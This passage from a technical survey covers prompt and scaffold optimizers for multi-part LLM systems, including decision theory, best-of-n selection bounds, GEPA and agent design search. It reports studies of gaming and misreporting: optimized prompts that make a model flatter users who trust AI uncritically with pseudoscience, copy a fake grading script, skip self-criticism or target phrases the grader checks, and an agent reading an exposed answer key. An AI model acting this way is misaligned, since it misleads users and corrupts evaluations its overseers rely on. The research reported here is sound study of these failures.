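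The scaffold's memory rules also affect whether tuning the parts produces a coherent whole. Yüksel and Saldi call a team partially nested if, whenever one member's action affects what another member knows, the second member also has the information the first acted on. A scaffold meets this condition if it gives the executor the planner's full prompt along with the plan. If the executor gets only the plan, the planner has to use it to pass on facts as well as instructions, and this incentive to signal can make the team's optimization problem nonconvex.

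There is also no efficient general method for finding the best joint rules. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time when agents each have partial information about a changing environment and act for a fixed number of steps. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the problem is this hard even with only two agents. The general static team problem is also NP-hard, which *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits to Tsitsiklis and Athans.

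These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, so a design search could still find a very good bug-fixing agent. But they suggest that when an optimizer runs out of helpful single edits, there will be no quick, general way to check whether it has reached the best system or only the equivalent of convention X.

### Calls that do not remember earlier calls

The planner and the executor have separate prompts, so an optimizer can give each its own rule. A different problem arises when several calls share one prompt and none has a record of the others. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

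The driver is in a bar, planning the trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. The second leads home and is worth 4. Passing both means spending the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second one the driver won't remember having passed the first.

A fixed rule gives the same action at both exits, so always leaving the highway earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If the driver instead continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

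$$V(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2$$

A coin toss at each exit earns 1.25. The best rule is to continue with probability 2/3, which earns 4/3.

Randomness helps here only because the same rule applies twice. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following earlier work by Isbell, that when no decision point can recur within a run, some fixed rule does at least as well as any random one. Yüksel and Saldi similarly report that private randomness doesn't improve the best result in dynamic teams, where every act has its own rule.

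A driver who can't randomize and has planned to continue runs into trouble when reconsidering at an exit. Since the trip will pass both exits, this one is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth $\tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 4 = 2$, twice the value of the motel. But a driver who reasons this way will leave at the first exit and get 0.

A milder conflict remains if the driver can randomize. Under the 2/3 rule, the driver reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so the chance that this is the first exit is 3/5. If the driver could now pick a new rule for this exit and any later one, the best choice would be to continue with probability 1/3. The only rule the driver would not want to revise this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which earns about 1.19.

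Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox, because a driver at one exit controls only the action at that exit. If the driver would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, then leaving now is worth $\tfrac25\cdot 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth $\tfrac35(\tfrac13\cdot 4+\tfrac23\cdot 1)+\tfrac25\cdot 1$, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, sort the replies to their example largely by what a driver at an exit can control. Most replies arrive at the 2/3 rule, but a driver who assumes a new rule will also apply at later exits arrives at 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein see no decisive reason to prefer either assumption.

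But treating each decision separately doesn't guarantee a good plan. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person who forgets an earlier move can stay with an inferior pair of actions, because changing either action alone gains nothing. Convention X persists for the same reason. Aumann and colleagues accept that separate decisions may not lead to the best plan, and say of the driver that "coordination can take place only before he starts out".

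Neither side was writing about language models, so applying the example to agent loops is an inference, though not a great stretch. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that Isbell interpreted such a decision-maker as an organization whose many agents share the same interests, act at different times and follow simple instructions. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetfulness, where the decisions have different rules, from absent-mindedness, where one rule covers several decisions. A planner and a reviewer with separate prompts and no shared history would be forgetful. A reviewer that gets the same prompt in both rounds, and isn't told which round it is in, would be absent-minded.

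An ordinary agent loop avoids the problem because each call receives the text of earlier calls. The problem can return when the scaffold shortens the history or starts a fresh call. Suppose the executor starts afresh at each of two checkpoints, with no record of how many have passed, and must either submit the repair or keep working. Submitting at the first checkpoint is premature and worth 0, and submitting at the second is worth 4. Continuing past both uses up the calls and leaves a partial repair worth 1. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an optimizer that scores whole rollouts could settle on a prompt that makes the executor continue about two-thirds of the time at each checkpoint. A call that worked out the best rule from its own position might submit more often and lower the average score. A well-optimized system could therefore seem to ignore its own estimates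 when its calls are judged one at a time.

A line in the memory file that counts checkpoints would raise the score to 4, three times the best random rule's score. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids by assumption, but a design search can add them. A prompt optimizer that can't change the memory rules can reach at most 4/3.

Later work has asked how to compute good rules for such problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) reports that the best rule to adopt in advance is hard to find or even approximate. It instead studies two kinds of equilibrium, in which the player takes the best action at each decision point given the rule everywhere else. The best advance rule is always an equilibrium of both kinds, but worse rules can be equilibria too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) adds that an equilibrium always exists under causal decision theory,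 which evaluates an action by its effects while holding the player's other choices fixed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm poker researchers rely on heavily, doesn't extend to imperfect recall beyond narrow classes of games.

Calls in a composite system may also be similar without being identical, for example when one model plays two roles under different prompts. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers environments where other parts behave according to a function $F(p)$ of the agent's own policy $p$. If $F$ is differentiable, causal reasoning at the time of each decision is compatible with the policy that is best to choose in advance, provided the agent has suitable beliefs about which of the decision-makers it might be. Other policies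 may also be compatible with such reasoning. If $F$ is discontinuous, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs make the best policy compatible with causal reasoning. Prompted models may well behave discontinuously, for example if a slight change in wording turns a reviewer that approves everything into one that always objects. Scoring whole rollouts avoids the need for the right beliefs, since the optimizer compares policies by their results.

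### How much pressure selection applies

An optimizer's chance of coming across a better system depends on how it searches. Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest method: draw $n$ candidates independently from one fixed source, score them all and keep the highest. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this shifts the probabilities. If $P(y)$ is the probability of candidate $y$ before selection and $Q(y)$ is its probability afterwards, the divergence is

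$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with logarithms to base 2.

If ties never happen, we can describe each candidate by the share $u$ of the source's output that scores below it. Before selection, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

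Many papers gave this formula as the exact value for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a source gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. A bad answer is selected only if all $n$ draws are bad, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, or one bit, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

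For $n=30$ the bound is about 2.4 nats, or 3.5 bits. It grows slowly, to 3.1 nats for 60 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Selection also can't make any type of candidate more than $n$ times as likely, because a candidate of that type has to appear among the draws first. If a proposer wrote a scaffold that pursued one goal consistently once in a million attempts, the best of 30 would be such a scaffold at most 30 times in a million. This kind of search is therefore likely to produce a coherent design only if such designs are already fairly common among the proposals.

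Repeated search avoids the limit because each round starts from the previous round's winner, so the source keeps changing. Suppose a good scaffold needs ten edits, and each appears independently in one proposal out of 30. A single proposal would contain all ten about once in $6\times10^{14}$ attempts. If the search instead makes 30 proposals per round and keeps an edit that helps, it has a 64% chance of finding any given edit in a round. Even if the edits have to come in a fixed order, finding all ten takes about 16 rounds, or 470 proposals.

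This arithmetic works only if each edit raises the score by itself, and the two edits in the convention example don't. If each of those two edits appears independently in 1 out of 30 proposals, 1 in 900 contains both, and a round of 30 proposals has about a 3% chance of including one with both.

A proposer that reads the records of earlier rollouts can greatly improve these odds. Knowing which of 30 candidates won gives at most 4.9 bits of information, while a log of a failed repair can run to many pages. If the log shows that the planner's line numbers were out of date by the time the executor used them, the proposer may well suggest changing both prompts. The chance of the joint edit could then rise from one in 900 to one in two. GEPA and Meta-Harness both give their proposers such records, so the best-of-$n$ bound doesn't limit how far they can change a system. How useful a record is depends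 on how well the proposer can trace a failure to its causes.

### Distance and reward hacking

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) tests whether the distance an optimizer has moved a system shows how likely the system is to exploit flaws in its score. It compares three ways to optimize a language model system: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising prompts that it reuses on later tasks. All three change the probabilities of the system's outputs, so Wahi describes them with the same two quantities, the distance $d$, which is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gap $g$, which is the average score minus the average true reward.

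Moving further from the starting distribution doesn't always make a system more vulnerable to a faulty grader. Suppose a system has three possible outputs, each with probability 1/3 at the start. All three are worthless, but the grader gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. Moving to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 covers a distance of 0.280 nats and reduces the gap between average score and true value from 0.33 to 0.15. Moving to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 covers only 0.013 nats but increases the gap to 0.40. Direction matters more than distance here, and the same is probably true of coherence. Changing a few words in two prompts could move the bug-fixing agent from convention X to Y, while adding a hundred lines of advice about particular tasks might leave it at X.

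Distance does provide a ceiling. If the grader's error always lies within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}| \;\le\; M\sqrt{d/2}$$

In the shorter move above, the inequality allows a change of up to 0.08 and the actual change is 0.07, so the bound is quite informative. It isn't informative for best-of-30, because with $d$ at its bound of 2.4 nats and $M=1$, the inequality allows a change of 1.1, more than the largest change possible. Combining the two bounds gives no useful guarantee once $n$ reaches 20.

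Wahi also works through a system with five outputs. In one version, the grader most overrates two low-quality outputs that are rare at the start. Best-of-$n$ selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at $n=8$, then lowers it toward 0.10 as the worst of the overrated outputs takes over. At $n=30$, the true reward has fallen to 0.50 while the score is still rising. A restricted family of policies, which stands in for a prompt optimizer with a limited budget, can't concentrate on the rare outputs and still has a true reward of 0.60 at its limit. If the grader instead overrates the most common output, that family does badly too, with a true reward of 0.04 and a score of 0.87. These exact calculations on an invented system show that no ranking of the methods holds for every grader, but they don't show how often real optimizers hack their scores.

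Under this framework, a limit on prompt edits is also weaker than a limit on distance, because one short instruction can change behaviour greatly while a long addition may barely change it. When a system combines methods, for example by sampling 30 replies under an optimized prompt and returning the best, the best-of-$n$ bound limits only the distance from the optimized prompt's replies. It doesn't limit the distance from the original system, and KL divergences don't generally add up in a way that would provide such a limit. A prompt can make an exploit more common and selection can then amplify it, so Wahi recommends testing the combined system even after testing each component.

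Much of what a design search changes falls outside these three categories. New tools, permissions and retrieval rules can make new behaviours possible. Wahi gives the example of a change that lets an agent read the file system, which exposes an answer key. The edit might be a single line of code, but if the original system could not produce the resulting behaviour, the KL divergence from it would be infinite.

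## Experiments with prompt and program optimizers

Most developers write prompts by trying a wording, reading some outputs and trying another. Since about 2023, researchers have built optimizers that automate this process. In DSPy, an early framework, the developer declares what each model call takes in and returns, and the framework fills in the prompts. Its basic optimizer runs the system on training tasks, keeps the steps from runs that scored well, and inserts them into the prompts as worked examples. In the bug-fixing agent, the planner's prompt would gain a few bug reports, each with a plan that led to a successful repair.

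MIPROv2 (2024), part of DSPy, searches over both instructions and examples. As Agrawal and colleagues configured it, it generates 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each module (a call with its own prompt) and looks for the best combination. There are 324 combinations for one module and about 105,000 for two, so MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose what to try next. It can replace the planner's and the executor's prompts in the same trial, but only with texts it has already generated.

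TextGrad and Trace, also from 2024, use written criticism as well as scores. TextGrad passes feedback on the final output back through the earlier steps, much as neural network training passes back numerical errors. Trace records which prompts and pieces of code contributed to an output and gives a language model that record along with the feedback. Trace can treat ordinary functions as adjustable, so it optimizes programs as well as prompts.

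### How GEPA works

GEPA (2025) combines written feedback with an evolutionary search. It learns from one set of tasks, the feedback set, and uses another, the selection set, only to compare candidates. The pool of candidates starts with just the original system. Each round then has five steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Pick one of its modules, taking them in turn.
3. Run the system on three feedback tasks and collect the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with any text from the grader, such as compiler errors.
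4. Give all this to a language model, which rewrites that module's prompt.
5. Run the whole system again on the same three tasks. If the average score rises, add the new version to the pool and score it on every selection task. Otherwise discard it.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

In every round, GEPA changes a single prompt but evaluates the change by the result of the whole system. The standard instruction for step 4 is to provide "niche and domain specific factual information about the task" as well as any strategy that generalizes, so GEPA collects facts about particular tasks by design.

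Three tasks are very few for the test in step 5. In the earlier example, removing a conflict between planner and reviewer raised the success rate from 74% to 80%. If all results are independent, a test on three tasks accepts that edit 37% of the time and the reverse edit 24% of the time. The selection set, which has up to 300 tasks in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, can later correct many of these mistakes.

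In step 1, GEPA notes which candidates have the highest score so far on each selection task, including ties. It removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on some. It then picks from the remaining candidates, called the Pareto set, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each has the highest score. A candidate with a poor average can still be picked if it solves a few tasks that the others fail, whereas a greedy search would always build on the candidate with the best average.

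This can help with the convention problem from the previous section. Suppose a mismatched version, in which only the planner has switched, passes the three-task test, which has a 6% chance of happening. If it solves 20% of tasks, independently of the 60% that the original solves, it will be best or tied for best on 52% of the selection tasks, compared with 92% for the original. GEPA would then build on the mismatched version 36% of the time, and a rewrite of the executor's prompt could complete the switch. But if the mismatched version solves only bugs that the original also solves, the original dominates it and GEPA drops it.

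GEPA has an optional merge step that can combine several changes at once. It takes two candidates that share an ancestor and have improved different modules, and builds a system with both improvements. Where both have changed the same module, the merged system uses the higher-scoring candidate's version. GEPA skips the merge if either candidate has a lower average score than the ancestor. Each half of the switch from one convention to another lowers the score until the other half is in place, so merging can't produce that switch.

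### Results against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, four of which use systems with several modules. HotpotQA consists of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia pages, and HoVer involves finding the pages needed to check a claim. In IFBench, the system drafts an answer and then rewrites it to satisfy precise constraints. In PUPA, the system uses an untrusted outside model while hiding the user's personal details from it. The two mathematics benchmarks use a single model call, so they provide no evidence about coordination between parts.

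The RL method in the comparison is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in the version for multi-call programs that Ziems and colleagues developed. The figures are percentages on held-out tasks:

| | Qwen3 8B, average of six | Qwen3 8B, AIME-2025 only | GPT-4.1 Mini, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 45.2 | 27.3 | 53.0 |
| RL (GRPO) | 48.9 | 38.0 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 20.0 | 58.7 |
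| Trace | not tested | not tested | 56.3 |
| TextGrad | not tested | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 32.0 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 32.0 | 66.4 |

GEPA beat RL by about six points on average, using 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts per benchmark compared with RL's 24,000. RL did better on AIME-2025, where each system attempted 30 competition problems five times. RL got 57 of the 150 answers right and GEPA got 48. The RL baseline may not have been very strong, since 24,000 rollouts raised its HotpotQA score by only one point, from 42.3% to 43.3%. It also trained a small set of added weights, although full training on a version of HoVer produced a similar gap.

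Much of GEPA's gain came from Pareto selection. On the four multi-module benchmarks, GEPA improved Qwen3 8B by 12.4 points on average, while a version that always built on the best candidate gained 6.1. In one run, this greedy version found a single improvement and used the rest of its budget failing to refine it. One would expect this from the theory of person-by-person optimization.

Merging raised GPT-4.1 Mini's overall score by about one point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by about 2.5, mostly because its IFBench score dropped from 38.6% to 28.2%, below the unoptimized system's 36.9%. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges and the way they divided the budget. Improvements that hurt each other when combined would be a sign of parts working against each other, but the 38.6% and 28.2% scores come from separate searches, so the drop can't be attributed to combining prompts alone.

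Prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9 points, more than MIPROv2, TextGrad or Trace achieved by optimizing for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Much of what GEPA writes must therefore concern the tasks rather than the quirks of one model. For example, the prompt for HotpotQA's second search began as a one-line instruction to produce a query. The optimized version adds that the first search often covers only one of the relevant entities, and that the new query should target whatever is still missing. One module's prompt now takes account of what another module does. The prompt also contains an example about the population of Madeira, which looks more like a lesson from a particular question.

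### Can separate optimizers agree on a code?

In those experiments, one optimizer rewrote all the prompts and every module used the same model. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) tests a harder setup, in which two models from different providers each have their own GEPA optimizer, which reads only that model's side of the record. The sender sees a string of letters and describes it in a message made of two symbols. The receiver must then pick the right string from a list. The only feedback either model gets is whether the pick was correct.

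In the easier game, a string has four letters from an alphabet of eight, and a message has twelve symbols. Three symbols are enough to identify one letter, so each letter in the string can have its own three-symbol block. The pairs settled on such codes, which also worked for new strings. Successful pairs could still communicate after the researchers removed the record of earlier rounds, because the optimizers had written the code into both prompts.

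In the harder game, a string has three letters from an alphabet of six, and a message is only eight symbols long. Giving each letter its own block would take nine symbols, but the sender can fit the string into eight by treating it as a number from 0 to 215 and writing it in binary. The pairs stayed near chance until the researchers made three changes, and even then only some runs succeeded. The researchers penalized the sender for using one message for two strings, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view, and optimized the sender before the receiver.

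Separate tuning with a shared score worked when the models could build the code letter by letter, since one correct pick could reveal the meanings of up to four letters. In the harder game, the whole string determines the message, so there is less partial progress to reward. The penalty also gave the sender its own score, so success in that game is weaker evidence that selection on a shared result is enough to coordinate two parts.

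### Choices that decide whether optimization works

The outcome also depends on choices an engineer makes before the optimizer starts. Nie and colleagues studied the starting program, the length of the record the optimizer gets from each rollout, and the number of rollouts it gets at once.

One experiment tested how the starting program affects optimization by using Trace to write machine learning code for two public prediction contests. The optimizer began with either one large function or separate functions for steps such as preparing the data and training the model. In a contest to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship disappeared, the best program that started from separate functions beat 86.6% of leaderboard entries, compared with 72.7% for the single function. In a contest to predict house prices, the single function did better, beating 75.6% of entries compared with 54.6%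 for the separate functions. The spaceship result is less solid because average accuracy over five runs was almost identical (79.69% and 79.65%). Across these two contests, dividing the program into parts had no consistent effect on how well it could be optimized.

The optimizer can also overfit. In one spaceship run, its edits increasingly fit the training data at the expense of new data, even though every step trained a fresh model. Nie and colleagues call this "meta-overfitting" because the sequence of edits overfits.

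To test how the length of the gameplay record affects results, Nie and colleagues had an optimizer write Python programs that play Atari games. In one condition, it revised the program after receiving a single move and its immediate reward. In the other, it received between 25 and 400 moves, depending on the game. The longer record worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while single moves worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest. The researchers suggest that Space Invaders needs the longer record because shooting and dodging have delayed consequences. An optimizer given one move at a time can't learn that an early move caused a later loss, but in some games the immediate reward is evidently a good enough guide.

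Batch size had no consistent effect either. Of eight difficult reasoning tasks, three had the highest held-out accuracy when the optimizer was given one example per update, three with three examples, and two with five. With three runs per setting, the uncertainty was often as large as the differences between batch sizes.

Nie and colleagues then tested 18 combinations of starting scaffold, batch size and record length on command-line tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the scaffold's source code, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the tasks. The resulting scaffolds scored from 33% to 80% on held-out tasks from TBLite, the benchmark that also supplied the training tasks, and from 13% to 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the optimizer never used. The scaffold with the best TBLite score scored only 27% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

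Nie and colleagues conclude that scaffold optimization is sensitive to all three choices. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because each score comes from one run on 15 tasks, so a single task changes it by 6.7 points. If all 18 scaffolds had the same true TBLite success rate of 53%, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 13 points in their scores. The actual standard deviation is 11. It is also unclear how much the optimization helped. One of the two starting scaffolds, divided into four modules, scored 60% on TBLite and 20% on Terminal-Bench before any optimization. Its nine optimized versions averaged 54% on TBLite and 23% on Terminal-Bench.

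A follow-up experiment looked at how to divide a limited amount of text between more tasks and longer records. If the optimizer sees $B$ tasks with $L$ steps each, it reads roughly

$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}}L)$$

tokens (the units in which models process text), where $c_{\text{code}}$ is the length of the scaffold, $c_{\text{task}}$ the fixed text per task and $c_{\text{step}}$ the length of one logged step. On TBLite, a good choice was to set $L$ to about two-thirds of $c_{\text{task}}/c_{\text{step}}$, or eight steps. The same fraction gave about 51 steps on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and came within a point of the best tested setting at each of five budgets. A rule fitted to DeepSWE did less well on TBLite, where it missed the best setting by 18 points at one budget. Across both benchmarks, the longest record was best at only two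 of ten budgets.

### Bad starting prompts

GEPA can make a defective starting prompt worse. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, ran it from such a prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own optimizer, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same prompt. VISTA proposes labelled explanations for the failures, tests several of them in parallel and sometimes restarts from a random point.

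The standard version of GEPA keeps the original system in its pool and returns whichever candidate does best on the selection tasks. A ten-point fall therefore suggests that scores on those tasks poorly predicted scores on the test questions.

GEPA often recovers from bad prompts, though. *ESPO* (2026), which also presents a rival optimizer, started GEPA from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets. GEPA raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 70.9%, compared with 74.7% for the rival, and the two tied near the maximum on GSM8K. On a tweet sentiment classification task, GEPA's prompt was 1.7 times as long as the rival's, contained redundant rules and scored six points lower.

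Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, also report that the benefit of prompt optimization varies widely between tasks. To study why, they divide the variance in reward into two parts. For a reward $r$ and a prompt $\pi$, this is

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) = \operatorname{Var}_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\pi]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid\pi)\big]$$

The first term measures how much average reward differs between prompts, and the second measures how much reward varies under the same prompt. If the second is much larger, an optimizer that tests each prompt on a few rollouts will mostly select prompts that scored well by chance.

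### When new tasks arrive

A developer who deploys an agent will probably want to optimize it again when new kinds of task come up. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026) tests how well optimizers handle this. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, who wrote the paper, work at RELAI, which sells the winning method, RELAI-VCL. They first gave each optimizer 200 rollouts on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then tested the resulting agents on those tasks plus ten new ones, before giving each optimizer another 200 rollouts on all 22. The underlying model was GPT-5.5.

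GEPA raised the success rate on the first 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%. On the enlarged set, its agent scored 54.5%, slightly below the unoptimized agent's 56.8%. These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each agent attempted each task only twice. The numbers of successful attempts were:

| | First 12 tasks (of 24) | Ten new tasks (of 20) | All 22 tasks (of 44) | All 22 after second round (of 44) |
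|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 24 | 32 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 32 | 34 |

GEPA initially gained two successful attempts, then fell short by one on the enlarged set. The drop was larger on the new tasks, from ten successes to seven, but this is only about one standard error if the attempts are independent. Two attempts at the same task usually have related results, which weakens the evidence further. Meta-Harness, the design search, had 14 successes on the new tasks, one more than RELAI's method.

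The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, which is better evidence of overfitting. The 103-line version used in the transfer test included a general checklist and three lessons named after particular tasks. The lesson for a task about setting up a web server gives the folder where the file "hello.html" usually belongs and mentions an earlier failure with error 404. A lesson from the second round, when GEPA's score recovered to 72.7%, lists phrases that the grader checks for in the output of a statistics program. This advice is of little use on other tasks.

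RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also filters out narrow shortcuts. That is plausible, but the comparison with GEPA doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because RELAI-VCL could also edit tools and code while GEPA could edit only the prompt. A version of GEPA that could edit code produced no valid candidate.

The more general additions raise a different problem, because an agent that follows them could do well on many new tasks while aiming only to pass the tests. RELAI-VCL added steps for finding test scripts and checking the work against them before the agent finishes, and GEPA's web server lesson also begins with reading the test script.

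### Exploits in plain English

Because an optimized prompt is ordinary text, people can read what the optimizer has added. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), used this to study reward hacking. They ran GEPA and RL in three environments with deliberately exploitable rewards:

- Hinted questions. Half of a set of multiple-choice questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward favours following the hint.
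- Targeted sycophancy. Simulated users describe mistaken or speculative beliefs. The reward favours agreement, but only with users whose history shows that they trust AI uncritically.
- Word chains. The model links words through common phrases and then lists possible flaws in its own chain. A language model grades the result and reads the list, so admitting flaws can cost reward.

In all three environments, a clear majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. RL-trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it first, which puts RL at a disadvantage in this comparison.

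One sycophancy prompt explicitly told the model to search the user's history for signs of scepticism or trust, such as consulting doctors or acting on advice "without review", and then to debunk the beliefs of sceptical users and confirm those of trusting ones. RL-trained models, by contrast, very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the descriptions of hacking from the prompts. This generally lowered both the hacking rate and the reward that GEPA had been optimizing, and raised performance on the intended task. The remaining text sometimes still caused some hacking. Some of the hinted questions included a fake grading script. One leftover line described the model as a logic engine that interacts with such a script, and the model copied the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy environment,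 a leftover list of jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" led the model to support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

RL still achieved higher rewards than any optimized prompt in two of the three environments. Showing GEPA sample replies from an RL-trained model closed part of the gap. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

A prompt also shows only what the optimizer had to add. In an early version of the word chain environment, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so GEPA didn't need to put that trick in the prompt. A readable scaffold could likewise contain a model with habits that aren't written in any prompt.

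### Is a written rule a goal?

The sycophancy prompt first mentions maximizing reward, which sounds like a goal, but the rest is a fixed procedure. If the grader started to reward disagreement, the prompted system would presumably keep agreeing with trusting users until GEPA rewrote the prompt. The outer optimizer looks for new ways to get reward, and the system carries out what the optimizer finds. Deleting the description of a hack reduced the hacking, which fits this reading. A system that sought reward on its own might have found another way to get it, though these short tasks gave it little opportunity.

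Other written instructions come closer to goals. The HotpotQA prompt is an instruction to find whatever documents are still missing, which requires a different query for each question. Telling the bug-fixing agent "make sure invoices appear in date order, and find a way to check" would also describe an outcome. A prompt optimizer could write either that instruction or the rule "run the tests before finishing", and the two might score the same if every training project has tests.

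An outcome described in one prompt is still not necessarily a goal of the composite system, because the planner and the reviewer have their own prompts and may work toward something else. A model may also fail to pursue an aim that its prompt states. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it looked for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. These prompts had to keep the information needed to solve the problems and could not contradict the task. GEPA found one that still asked for the answer but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. The trivia lowered accuracy from 76% to 10%, because the model usually ended its reply by copying the placeholder for the answer instead of giving one.

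These optimizers clearly meet only the first of the five conditions for selection toward coherence, a single score for the whole system. Even then, the harder communication game needed a separate penalty for the sender. MIPROv2 and an optimizer that rewrites a scaffold's entire source code can both change several prompts together, but GEPA changes one prompt per round and merges only candidates that score at least as well as their common ancestor. Inconsistency lowers the score only if it affects the final result, although the time limits on Terminal-Bench also penalize wasted effort. Batches of three tasks and tests on 12 or 15 are far too small to detect a modest conflict between parts, while selection sets of 300 come closer. The tasks in most of these experiments also vary too little, because the optimizer works on one kind of question at a time. Terminal-Bench is more varied, but with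 only 12 training tasks, GEPA could raise its score by writing a separate lesson for some of them.

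## Experiments with automated search over agent designs

A design search rewrites the scaffold's code, so it can give the bug-fixing agent's reviewer a new tool or access to the planner's notes. Unlike GEPA, it can also switch the planner and the executor to a new convention in a single edit.

### The common loop

ADAS (2024), short for Automated Design of Agentic Systems, treats an agent as an ordinary program that takes a question, calls a language model and returns an answer. A language model can write such a program, so it can also propose new agents. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, set out the loop that ADAS and many later systems share:

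1. Start an archive with a few existing designs and their scores on the training tasks.
2. Choose which designs in the archive to show the proposing model.
3. Have the model write a new design and fix any errors that appear when the code runs.
4. Score the new design on the training tasks.
5. Add the design and its score to the archive, and return to step 2.

When the rounds run out, the developer usually deploys the design with the best score.

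ADAS shows the proposer every earlier design. AFlow, also from 2024, uses Monte Carlo tree search to grow a tree of workflows, each a modified version of its parent, and uses test results to decide which branch to extend. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at reprogramming itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this assumption is reasonable when the task is coding but not when it is, say, poetry. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed, hand-written routine to choose what to improve. Hyperagents remove this restriction by putting the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes into one editable program.

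Meta-Harness has hardly any fixed search procedure and lets a coding agent decide which earlier designs to study. HarnessX assembles scaffolds from standard components and puts each edit through fixed checks. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of recurring failures alongside the archive and records what each attempted repair achieved.

| Method | What the search can edit | How it treats new designs | How many it tries |
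|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | The whole program that answers a question | Stores them all and shows them all to the proposer | One per round |
| AFlow | A workflow written as code | Uses test results to choose which branch to extend | 20 rounds in the safety experiment below |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | Keeps successful variants as starting points for later ones | 80 on a coding benchmark |
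| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the code that proposes changes | Favours parents with high scores and few working offspring | 80 or 100 |
| Meta-Harness | One Python file with prompts, retrieval, memory and control flow | Stores every valid design and lets the proposer pick a starting point | Usually about 60 |
| HarnessX | Prompts, tools, memory, control flow and other components | Accepts an edit only if it passes fixed checks | Up to 15 rounds |
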